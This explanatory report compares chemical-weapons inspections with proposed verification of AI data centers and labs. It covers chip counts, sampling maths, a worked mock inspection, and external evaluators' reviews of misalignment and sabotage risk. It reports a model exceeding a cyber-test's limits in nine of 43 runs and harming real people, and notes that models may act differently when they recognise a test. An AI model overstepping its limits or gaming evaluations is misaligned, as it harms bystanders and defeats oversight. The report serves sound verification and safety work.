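A small OCPF would be unwise to hold a full rehearsal every year, because by a rough calculation the rehearsals would cost about 12 times as much as the inspections they prepare for. If five employees spend one day preparing and one day rehearsing, their 80 hours cost about $4,500 at the Commerce Department's rate of $56.52 an hour. A real inspection costs an American company about $12,000 on average, but at the worldwide rate an OCPF can expect one only every 32 years, so the cost works out to less than $400 a year.

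Rehearsing once, after notification, is much better value, because the firm pays the $4,500 only if inspectors are coming, and ten days is enough time to rehearse. Record-keeping can't wait until then, but a small firm could check its records by having one employee spend an afternoon each year tracing a single month's production from the logs to the declaration.

National authorities could reduce the cost further by supplying people to play the inspectors. An authority that can't do this for every small firm could hold one mock inspection at a larger plant and invite managers from smaller ones to watch. The managers wouldn't practice finding their own records under pressure, but they would lose only a day's work.

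## What inspectors would check at AI labs and data centers

No treaty obliges AI companies to declare their chips or models, and AI has no counterpart to the OPCW that could send inspectors to check them. Most outsiders who have examined these companies did so by invitation, on terms the companies helped write.

Researchers have nevertheless proposed what inspectors might do under a future treaty. Many proposals start with the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI models, because chips can be counted and large numbers of them are kept together in data centers. Inspectors could also examine the companies' records and test the models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, a United Nations agency, includes the behaviour of AI systems and the scale of the computing behind them among the things to verify.

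### Counting chips and measuring power

Inspectors would first compare the number of chips in the building with the number declared. They would then need to know that nobody added or removed chips after they left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors and the host jointly monitor the entrances, an idea it takes from the START nuclear arms treaty. It estimates that this monitoring could be ready in less than two years, since the fences and cameras that data centers already have are probably good enough. Inside the building, inspectors would more likely install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

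Counting the chips at a declared site does not detect chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. A similar check at a data center could confirm that the building has no hidden room of undeclared chips. Suppliers' documents and infrared satellite images could help find undeclared data centers. These methods would fail if a violator could train a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

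Electricity use gives inspectors a second way to check the chip count. Suppose an operator declares 40,000 identical chips that each draw 700 watts. At full load they need 28 megawatts, leaving aside cooling and other equipment. If the meter shows 35 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 7, which is enough to run 10,000 more chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the check is much weaker in a data center with a mixture of chips. Suppose an older chip draws 400 watts, and a newer one draws 700 but does three times as much work. Then 28 megawatts could supply 70,000 older chips or 40,000 newer ones, and the newer ones would do about 70 per cent more work. Inspectors would have to open the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) to find out which chips were installed.

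### Finding out what the chips did

A treaty might restrict training, in which a company builds a model, but allow inference, in which customers use a finished one. The same chips can do both. The multi-product plant in the 1989 West German trial posed a similar problem.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would verify how each declared data center used its chips in total. They could do this with a version of the mass balance:

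available chip-hours = training + inference + other work + idle time

A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs account for only 6.3 million, inspectors would ask about the other 900,000, enough to run every chip for almost four days.

This sum is harder to falsify than a chemical one in one respect, because a plant can buy raw material off the books, but a data center can't get extra chip-hours without extra chips. An operator who hid a training run would have to record the time as something else. Inference would be a safer label than idle time, because idle chips draw much less power than chips in use.

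The draft treaty therefore also considers technical limits on the chips. Large-scale training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while inference can usually run on much smaller groups. Slowing the connections between groups would hamper training but leave most inference unaffected. Another option is to restrict the numerical precision of the calculations, which could help separate AI from other work such as scientific simulation.

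At the company's offices, inspectors could interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. They would look for work that had been mislabelled in the data center's logs. For example, if a log showed only customer traffic, a project plan or a researcher's account of a training run would suggest that the log was wrong.

### How much access inspectors need

The proposals disagree about how often people need to be on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for continuous on-site verification at all declared chip clusters. It argues that governments already monitor many private facilities continuously and the IAEA increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections.

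*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes much more limited inspections, which would cover only the largest clusters and be designed to protect trade secrets. Inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. The paper notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War until the agreements of the early 1970s, which relied on satellites and other remote surveillance instead.

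The inspectors' job depends on whether remote monitoring works. If chips can reliably report what they are doing, inspectors only have to check occasionally that the reporting is intact. Otherwise, people have to monitor the chips in person, and a visit of 24 or 96 hours every few years, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would reveal very little about what happens between visits.

Random checks would be good at detecting large violations. Suppose a data center has 1,000 racks and inspectors open 50. If the operator has tampered with 100 racks, the inspectors will almost certainly find at least one. If only ten have been tampered with, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. The lower chance may be acceptable, because the training runs that most worry these researchers need a great many chips.

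*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would need large investments in new equipment.

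A trial inspection could settle some of these questions cheaply. A trial at even one willing data center would show how long it takes to match chips to a list and which records the operator doesn't keep. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes trial audits of data centers as one phase on the way to an international AI agency, but in mid-2025 this was still a proposal. The chemical weapons negotiators had results from trial inspections at several working plants almost four years before their treaty opened for signature.

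### Testing the models

Tests of AI models are the closest equivalent to chemical sampling, but their results are harder to interpret. A laboratory can determine whether a sample contains sarin, but there is no comparable test for whether a model would try to escape human control.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the talk about verifying and auditing AI safety is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove false. They report scores on tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the tests.

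A data center could declare its chips as precisely as a chemical plant declares its tonnages of chemicals. But inspectors could not measure whether an AI lab's models are "safe", so a treaty would first have to define more specific claims, such as that the company monitors all internal use of a model.

The timing of tests also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that this is too late because a company may already have used the model internally for months, and some of the worst risks could arise during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot show. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.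 Short inspection visits before each release would have the same weaknesses.

### What outside reviewers have seen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the AI company Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. At first, Anthropic mostly brought the evidence to METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For a March 2026 review of the next sabotage report, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions.

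A reviewer with this kind of access can catch mistakes much like those in chemical declarations. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey it was using to argue that its model could not automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, and considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

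In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

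The three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is like reading a chemical plant's fuller declaration without visiting the plant. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, whereas a company inspected by the OPCW has no veto over the inspection team's findings. Anthropic used neither power, and METR changed only minor points after hearing its comments.

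### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

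More access has not always meant more public evidence. In November METR used extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

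In managed access at a chemical plant, the company hides things from the inspectors, whereas Anthropic showed METR the evidence and hid it from everyone else. This arrangement is better for the evaluator, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which can differ from the company's on important points. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

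OpenAI announced its own pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators, Goodfire and Transluce. Two of the assessments differ a good deal in scope:

| Evaluator | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use |
| Transluce | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |

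OpenAI prepared for evaluators' visits by drawing up the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which cover a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The Verification Annex covers several of the same matters for chemical inspections, including interviews and objections to questions. States negotiated the chemical rules for all companies at once, but each AI evaluator has to negotiate its own with the company it is about to examine.

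This bargaining can yield less access than promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that its access is limited, but Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff. Such disclosure partly substitutes for the "uncertainty" in an OPCW report, since it lets readers see what the evaluators could not confirm.

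### Governments and regulators

Government testers have also had unusual access to models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general releases. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

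The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests. An inspection agreement would need rules for such tests, including who runs the model, on which network, and who may stop the test. Chemical inspectors leave the hands-on work to site staff. Doing the same in AI would be awkward, because a company that ran every test itself could influence the results. As a compromise, inspectors could design and run the tests on an isolated system that the company had secured.

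The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine general-purpose AI models offered in Europe, such as those behind ChatGPT, without an invitation from the company. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating serious risks from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a software interface or other technical means, including to the source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act as passed in 2024, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

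These powers let the Commission examine models, mostly from a distance, and the article on evaluations does not mention visits to data centers. The article does allow the Commission to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting access, to ask about its internal tests and safeguards. This would be much like the pre-inspection briefing at a chemical plant, but without a fixed time limit.

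Britain wants an international agreement. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
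- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts could become the basis for inspections, but the announcement does not specify who would choose the experts, whether they could enter a data center or whether a company could refuse them. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

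Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. The order matters for preparation because British chemical escorts get their authority at the plant from a domestic act. If governments agreed on independent checks without such laws, the experts would still need each company's consent to enter its sites.

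## Preparing an AI data center: a worked mock inspection

A data center operator could rehearse an inspection without waiting for a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible with today's technology, although they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

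In this invented example, an operator runs a building for an AI lab and declares 19,840 AI chips. The mock inspectors count 20,000. The extra 160 are spares and units under repair, so nobody has cheated, but the staff have to prove it.

### Where the 160 chips came from

The main hall has 620 racks. Each rack holds four servers with eight chips each:

620 × 4 × 8 = 19,840

A locked cage beside the loading dock holds another 20 servers. Twelve are spares (96 chips) and eight are waiting for repair (64 chips).

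The imaginary agreement requires the operator to declare every AI chip in the building. The employee who filled in the form took the number from the lab's scheduler, the software that assigns work to servers. The scheduler lists only servers in service. Some American chemical companies made a similar mistake when they based their declarations on sales instead of production.

A gap like this would be normal. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster with 504 chips in 63 servers, three of which were spares. At that ratio, a building with 20,000 chips would have about 950 spare chips. Broken servers are common too. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If that rate applied to the 2,500 servers here, 50 to 125 would fail every month.

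Several records together would account for the 160 chips, and no single company holds them all:

| What the inspectors need to know | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| When the 12 spares arrived | Receiving log with serial numbers | Operator, on site |
| Whether more servers arrived than the log shows | Shipping list | Server maker |
| Why eight servers are out of the racks | Repair tickets | Server maker's service department |
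| When those eight stopped working for the lab | Scheduler log | Lab, in another city |
| Whether any chips have left the building | Dispatch and disposal records | Operator's head office |

A better form would have prevented the mistake. In January 2025 BIS, the US bureau that also hosts chemical inspections, issued a rule requiring approved data center operators to account for their chips twice a year, including chips not yet installed and chips lost through damage, failure or relocation. An operator completing these accounts would have had to consider both the spares and the broken servers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the wider rule and stopped enforcing it, but had not formally rescinded it by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. A future agreement could still use the same categories.

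### The steps

The rehearsal needs four people to play the inspectors: two hardware engineers, someone with accounting experience, and an official who normally escorts inspectors. None of them should work for a competitor of the lab or the operator.

| Step | Staff | Documents | Chemical practice it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness survey, four months ahead | Two officials, a technical adviser, the site manager, the lab's head of infrastructure | Chip inventory, rack map, receiving log, list of who holds each record | Japan's survey of Schedule 2 sites |
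| Notification | The authority's duty officer, contacts at the operator and the lab | Notice with inspectors' names, acknowledgement | OPCW notice and one-hour reply |
| Ten days of preparation | The operator's liaison officer, storeroom staff, a lab engineer, visiting officials | Updated inventory, draft briefing, visitor clearances, list of secrets | India's advance team |
| Briefing | Site manager, lab representative | Slides, site plan, copy of the declaration | Pre-inspection briefing |
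| Tour | Government escorts, site manager, security staff | Rack map, electrical plan | Quick site tour |
| Count and rack check | Two groups, each with an escort and a technician | Rack list, serial numbers, replacement log | Counting drums against the books |
| Log check | Lab engineer, technical adviser | Scheduler logs, repair tickets, electricity bills | Tracing monthly totals to batch logs |
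| Draft findings | Inspectors, escorts, site manager, lab representative | Draft report, list of open questions | Preliminary findings within 24 hours |
| Review of mistakes | Everyone | List of requests with the time each took | Discussion after the OPCW's course exercises |

### Before the inspectors arrive

The officials conducting the readiness survey can start with a list in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The list includes an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. They ask who holds each record, then have that person fetch one entry while the officials wait.

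In the example, this works for the receiving log. But the repair tickets are in the server maker's online portal, and only one technician has a login. The operator promises to get a second login.

Security rules need as much attention as the records. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable state hackers. In the most sensitive areas, it requires two people with the highest company clearance to be present at all times. Anyone without that clearance needs a continuous escort, with all activities logged, and nobody may bring a wireless device.

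These rules would apply to the government's escorts as well as the inspectors, so both would need to be escorted. If the inspectors split into two groups, the site would probably need four cleared employees per shift. A survey should cover whether the site has that many.

The notice arrives on a Monday morning. The operator must acknowledge it within an hour and then tell the lab, which rents some of the capacity to cloud customers and may have to tell them too. The lab also copies its logs and sends the authority a digital fingerprint of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The fingerprint would reveal changes made during the next ten days, but not changes made earlier. To detect those, the lab would have to deposit fingerprints throughout the year.

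Ten days' notice matches current OPCW practice and suits a first rehearsal, but it may be too long for a real AI inspection because technicians can remove a server in minutes, unlike a chemical reactor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times. With 48 hours' notice, the site would have to do most of its preparation during the survey.

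Officials visit again on the sixth day. They listen to the draft briefing, help staff find records and compare the declaration with the lab's scheduler. The declaration was copied from the scheduler, so the fact that both show 19,840 proves nothing, though it reassures everyone. The officials would have found the mistake if they had taken the receiving log to the cage and checked it there. They give no advice on the tour route, because advice on steering inspectors is the most harmful kind of coaching.

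### The cage by the loading dock

The site manager opens the briefing by describing the building, its power supply and its owner. The lab's representative then explains in general terms what the chips do and which outside customers use them. The briefing takes 45 minutes. Neither speaker explains whether the figure of 19,840 includes spares, and a brief explanation would have prevented most of the next day's work.

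On the tour, an inspector sees servers through the mesh of the locked cage and asks what they are. The site manager says they are spares, and the technician says they are broken. Both are partly right, but the inspectors have now heard two different explanations for the same servers.

A good escort would stop the guessing here by saying that the cage holds both kinds, that the staff will bring a list, and that the inspectors may count the servers now. A poor escort might say the cage is outside the declared area, which would be wrong and would make the inspectors more suspicious.

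The inspectors then count every server in the building. At 15 seconds a rack, one group needs about two and a half hours for the main hall. It finds 2,480 servers there and 20 in the cage, for a total of 20,000 chips if every server holds eight.

### Why 60 racks

Counting servers from outside does not show which chips are in them. A rack might hold newer, faster chips than the operator declared, or a server might be an empty case. The inspectors therefore choose 60 racks at random and compare their contents with the inventory.

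Suppose that 5 per cent of the racks are misdeclared. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a correct rack, so the chance that all 60 do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The chance of finding at least one misdeclared rack is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954, or about 95 per cent

This simple version lets inspectors pick the same rack twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for picks without repeats:

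chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

Here n is the number of racks, k the number misdeclared and m the number opened. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m racks from n. With 620 racks, 31 of them misdeclared, the exact chance is about 96 per cent. It falls quickly if fewer racks are wrong:

| Misdeclared racks out of 620 | Chance that 60 picks include at least one |
|---|---|
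| 31 (5%) | 96% |
| 12 (2%) | 71% |
| 5 (0.8%) | 40% |
| 1 | 10% |

Five racks hold 160 chips, which equals the gap in the example. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five bad racks, the inspectors would have to open about 280 racks, almost half the hall.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The choice is random, and the operator cannot predict or influence it. Each side could supply part of the number that starts the draw, so that neither controls the result.
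- The list includes every rack. Inspectors can't pick a rack that the operator left off the map.
- Nobody moves chips between racks during the check. Someone has to watch the doors, or the inspectors have to seal the racks they have finished.
- The inspectors recognise a misdeclared rack when they open it. If they do so only half the time, the chance of catching the 5 per cent falls from 95 to about 78 per cent.

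A rack that the operator can't open should count as misdeclared until somebody explains it, because otherwise the easiest way to cheat would be to claim that the key was lost.

Finding no bad racks means only that the inspectors would probably have found at least one if 5 per cent or more of the racks had been bad. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that the operator is honest.

Sampling would not have revealed the 160 extra chips either, since they are not in the racks. In the low-technology approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors look for a random sample of the chips they expect to find. This is a good way to discover that declared chips are missing, but to discover undeclared ones, the inspectors also have to count every chip in the building, including any in cupboards.

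### Wrong serial numbers in an honest building

In the rack check, four chips have serial numbers that do not match the inventory attached to the declaration, which is six months old.

This is about what one should expect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which the operator physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a building with 20,000 chips replaces 90 a year, or 45 in six months. If each is in a different rack, 7 per cent of the racks contain a chip that is not on the original list. An inspector who treats every wrong serial number as a misdeclaration will report false violations in almost any data center.

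The remedy is a replacement log that records the old serial number, the new one, the date and the rack, so that a technician can explain all four chips in a few minutes. Without the log, the staff can't distinguish routine repairs from a swap they should have declared. The log also has to show what happened to the old chips, which might still be repairable.

The chips' serial numbers are also harder to read than the labels on drums because the chips are inside the servers. The operator's management software can display the numbers, but a cheating operator could alter the display. Labels can be faked too. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result with a cryptographic identity check of a running chip.

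The mock inspectors therefore choose ten servers for a closer look. None of the chemical trials in 1989 disrupted production much, but pulling out one server without warning could stop the lab's entire training run, because the servers work in step. In Lablup's cluster, the median interruption lasted 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff did it by hand. If all 19,840 chips stood idle for 1.9 hours, the lab would lose about 38,000 chip-hours. Before anyone removes a server, a lab engineer should move its work to a spare while an inspector watches the rack.

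### Can anyone find the repair tickets?

The storeroom clerk produces the receiving log in 20 minutes. The serial numbers in it match those on the 12 spares, so 96 of the 160 chips are accounted for.

The repair tickets take much longer. The technician with the portal login is on leave, and the operator never got the second login it had promised to get. Staff at the server maker's support desk ask for written approval from head office. Meanwhile, the lab's engineer finds that the scheduler took the eight servers out of service on various dates in the spring.

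That log is useful but not enough. Lablup's recorded reasons for keeping servers out of training jobs included confirmed faults, slow performance and an operator's precaution. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that users of the Allen Institute for AI's clusters could take a suspect server off the scheduler themselves, which also flagged it for repair. An entry marked "out of service" therefore shows only that the lab's scheduler stopped sending work to a server, not that the server was broken or that nobody used it for something else.

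The mock inspectors can settle the matter in one of two ways:

**The tickets arrive before the draft is final.** The inspectors match them to the eight servers and record that the declared figure should have been 20,000. The operator then resubmits the declaration. The error is embarrassing but easy to correct, like a wrong production figure at a chemical plant.

**Nobody can produce the tickets.** The inspectors write that they could not account for 64 chips, the equivalent of an "uncertainty" in an OPCW report. They note the serial numbers and seal the eight servers so that nobody can replace them. The government then has to get the tickets from the server maker and perhaps accept another visit.

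Sixty-four chips are only 0.3 per cent of the building's total, far too few for the large training runs that a treaty would probably restrict. The unresolved finding still matters, because the inspectors cannot rule out that chips pass through the cage on their way to an undeclared site. They would probably ask about every other storeroom the operator runs.

If the search is failing, the organisers should let it fail. If an official quietly calls the server maker to rescue the exercise, the operator will not learn that it failed to keep the promise it made in the survey.

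### The review

The review takes half a day. Everyone works through the list of requests and how long each took, starting with the slowest. In the example, the operator agrees to:

- declare installed, spare and broken chips on separate lines;
- give three people access to the repair portal;
- require the server maker, by contract, to supply repair records within four hours;
- update the serial-number inventory every month.

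Participants then swap roles and replay the conversation at the cage. The site manager plays the inspector and hears how two different answers sound.

A later rehearsal should include an attempt to deceive the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. The organisers could, for instance, change the inventory for 31 racks without telling the people playing the inspectors, much as the French organisers planned a diversion of chemicals in 1989. This would show whether the inspectors recognise a rack that doesn't match the inventory when they open one, though a single run would not confirm the 95 per cent figure.

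### Where the chemical analogy strains

At many chemical plants, one company owns the equipment, runs the process and keeps the records. At a data center, different organisations do these jobs. The operator knows what is in the building, the lab knows what the chips are doing, and a cloud customer may know things about its own work that neither the operator nor the lab knows. Five organisations that shared a monitoring system for Lablup's cluster worked together to trace a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran at once. Lablup thinks no single team could have isolated it. Answering an inspector's question about the same cluster might also have required all five.

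The inspected government may have power over only some of these companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and pointed out that a country does not necessarily control a data center on its territory if a foreign company runs it. An escort can order the site manager to open a door, but may not be able to make the manager open a log that the parent company keeps abroad. The government has to settle access to such records when it licenses the building or signs the agreement.

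An operator that has applied to BIS for approval to receive controlled chips at a foreign data center without individual licences will already have done part of the preparation for an international inspection. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, list their customers where the law allows, and describe how they log activity and manage tenants' access.

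Digital evidence is also easier to change than paper. The organisers of the 1989 West German trial trusted a large company's records because the records had to agree with one another. In a data center, one piece of software may generate the inventory, the usage log and the summary, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence. Inspectors need at least one record that neither the operator nor the lab controls, such as the server maker's shipping list or the electricity supplier's meter readings.

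### Secrets that fit on a drive

A copy of a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) is the finished product, unlike a small sample from a chemical plant, which may reveal something about the process but isn't enough to run a factory. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that thieves can easily use stolen weights, but that the files, which run to terabytes, are far too large to memorise. Ideas about how to train a model are harder to use, but an inspector can memorise them.

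Escorts therefore have to protect two kinds of secrets in different ways:

| | Model weights | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| How they could leak | Through a cable, drive or network connection | Through a conversation, whiteboard or screen |
| What escorts should control | The inspectors' equipment | What staff say and what inspectors can see |
| How inspectors can still do their job | Read logs on the site's own screens and take approved printouts | Question staff about machine use, not training methods |

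RAND, an American research institute, considers research insights harder to protect than model weights because the insights are spread among many people and places. A lab that focuses only on protecting its weights may forget to wipe a whiteboard on the tour route.

Managed access also has to cover more of the building than at a chemical plant, where the company can often put a cover over one sensitive vessel. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every system with direct access to protected weights belongs in a specially isolated area, including the systems used to train and run the model. In the example building, this area could take up most of the main hall. The lab cannot close it without ending the inspection, so it has to let people in and restrict what they bring.

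The site should supply cameras without wireless connections, and its staff should take the photographs, as site staff already do for OPCW inspectors. Inspectors may want to search the logs with their own software, but a highly secure site might not allow it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. So the two sides would have to agree on a search tool months before the inspection and test it in the readiness survey.

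These rules will differ from building to building until there is a common standard. IAPS found no security standard made specifically for AI data centers. NIST, the US standards institute, is working on such standards and scheduled a workshop for July 2026. It would help if they covered visits by foreign inspectors as well as theft.

### Escorts who can read a log

A British escort team includes a chemist from Porton Down. An AI escort team would similarly need one adviser who knows servers and another who can tell whether a log excerpt is enough to answer the inspectors' question or would reveal a training method. Few governments have many such people, and AI companies can easily outbid them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers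 in frontier AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million.

The comparison overstates the problem for a chip count, which needs a good data center technician more than a leading AI researcher. The problem is more serious for the log check and model tests. Advisers' knowledge would also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision, while the chemical ones have stayed largely the same since 1997. A rehearsal from two years earlier might have used different chips, software and security rules.

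Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology, could accredit private auditors to check exported chips, but no such system exists yet. American AI companies have also agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026). These auditors could play the inspectors in a rehearsal. They would be less suitable as government escorts at a company that pays them, because an escort sometimes has to tell the company to let inspectors in.

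### What each party needs to have ready

An AI lab needs:

- a representative, reachable day and night, who can approve access to its systems and records;
- logs that show which servers were in service and when, with fingerprints deposited regularly outside the company;
- an engineer who can explain those logs and take a server out of use without stopping a training run;
- a list of its secrets, with another way to show compliance for each one it wants to hide;
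- contracts that tell cloud customers what inspectors may see.

A data center operator needs:

- one inventory of every AI chip in the building by serial number, including spares, broken units and chips still in boxes;
- a current rack map, and receiving, replacement, repair and disposal records that at least two people can open;
- contracts that oblige server makers and repair firms to produce their records within hours;
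- enough cleared staff to accompany two groups of inspectors at once;
- cameras, screens and a lockable workroom that meet its own security rules.

A government needs:

- legal power to enter the building and obtain records from companies that are not on the site, including foreign ones;
- a declaration form that defines which chips count and has separate lines for installed, spare and broken ones;
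- trained escorts, with a hardware adviser and a software adviser who do not work for the inspected companies;
- rules on inspectors' equipment, agreed before anyone travels;
- people who can play sceptical inspectors, and the patience to let a rehearsal go wrong.
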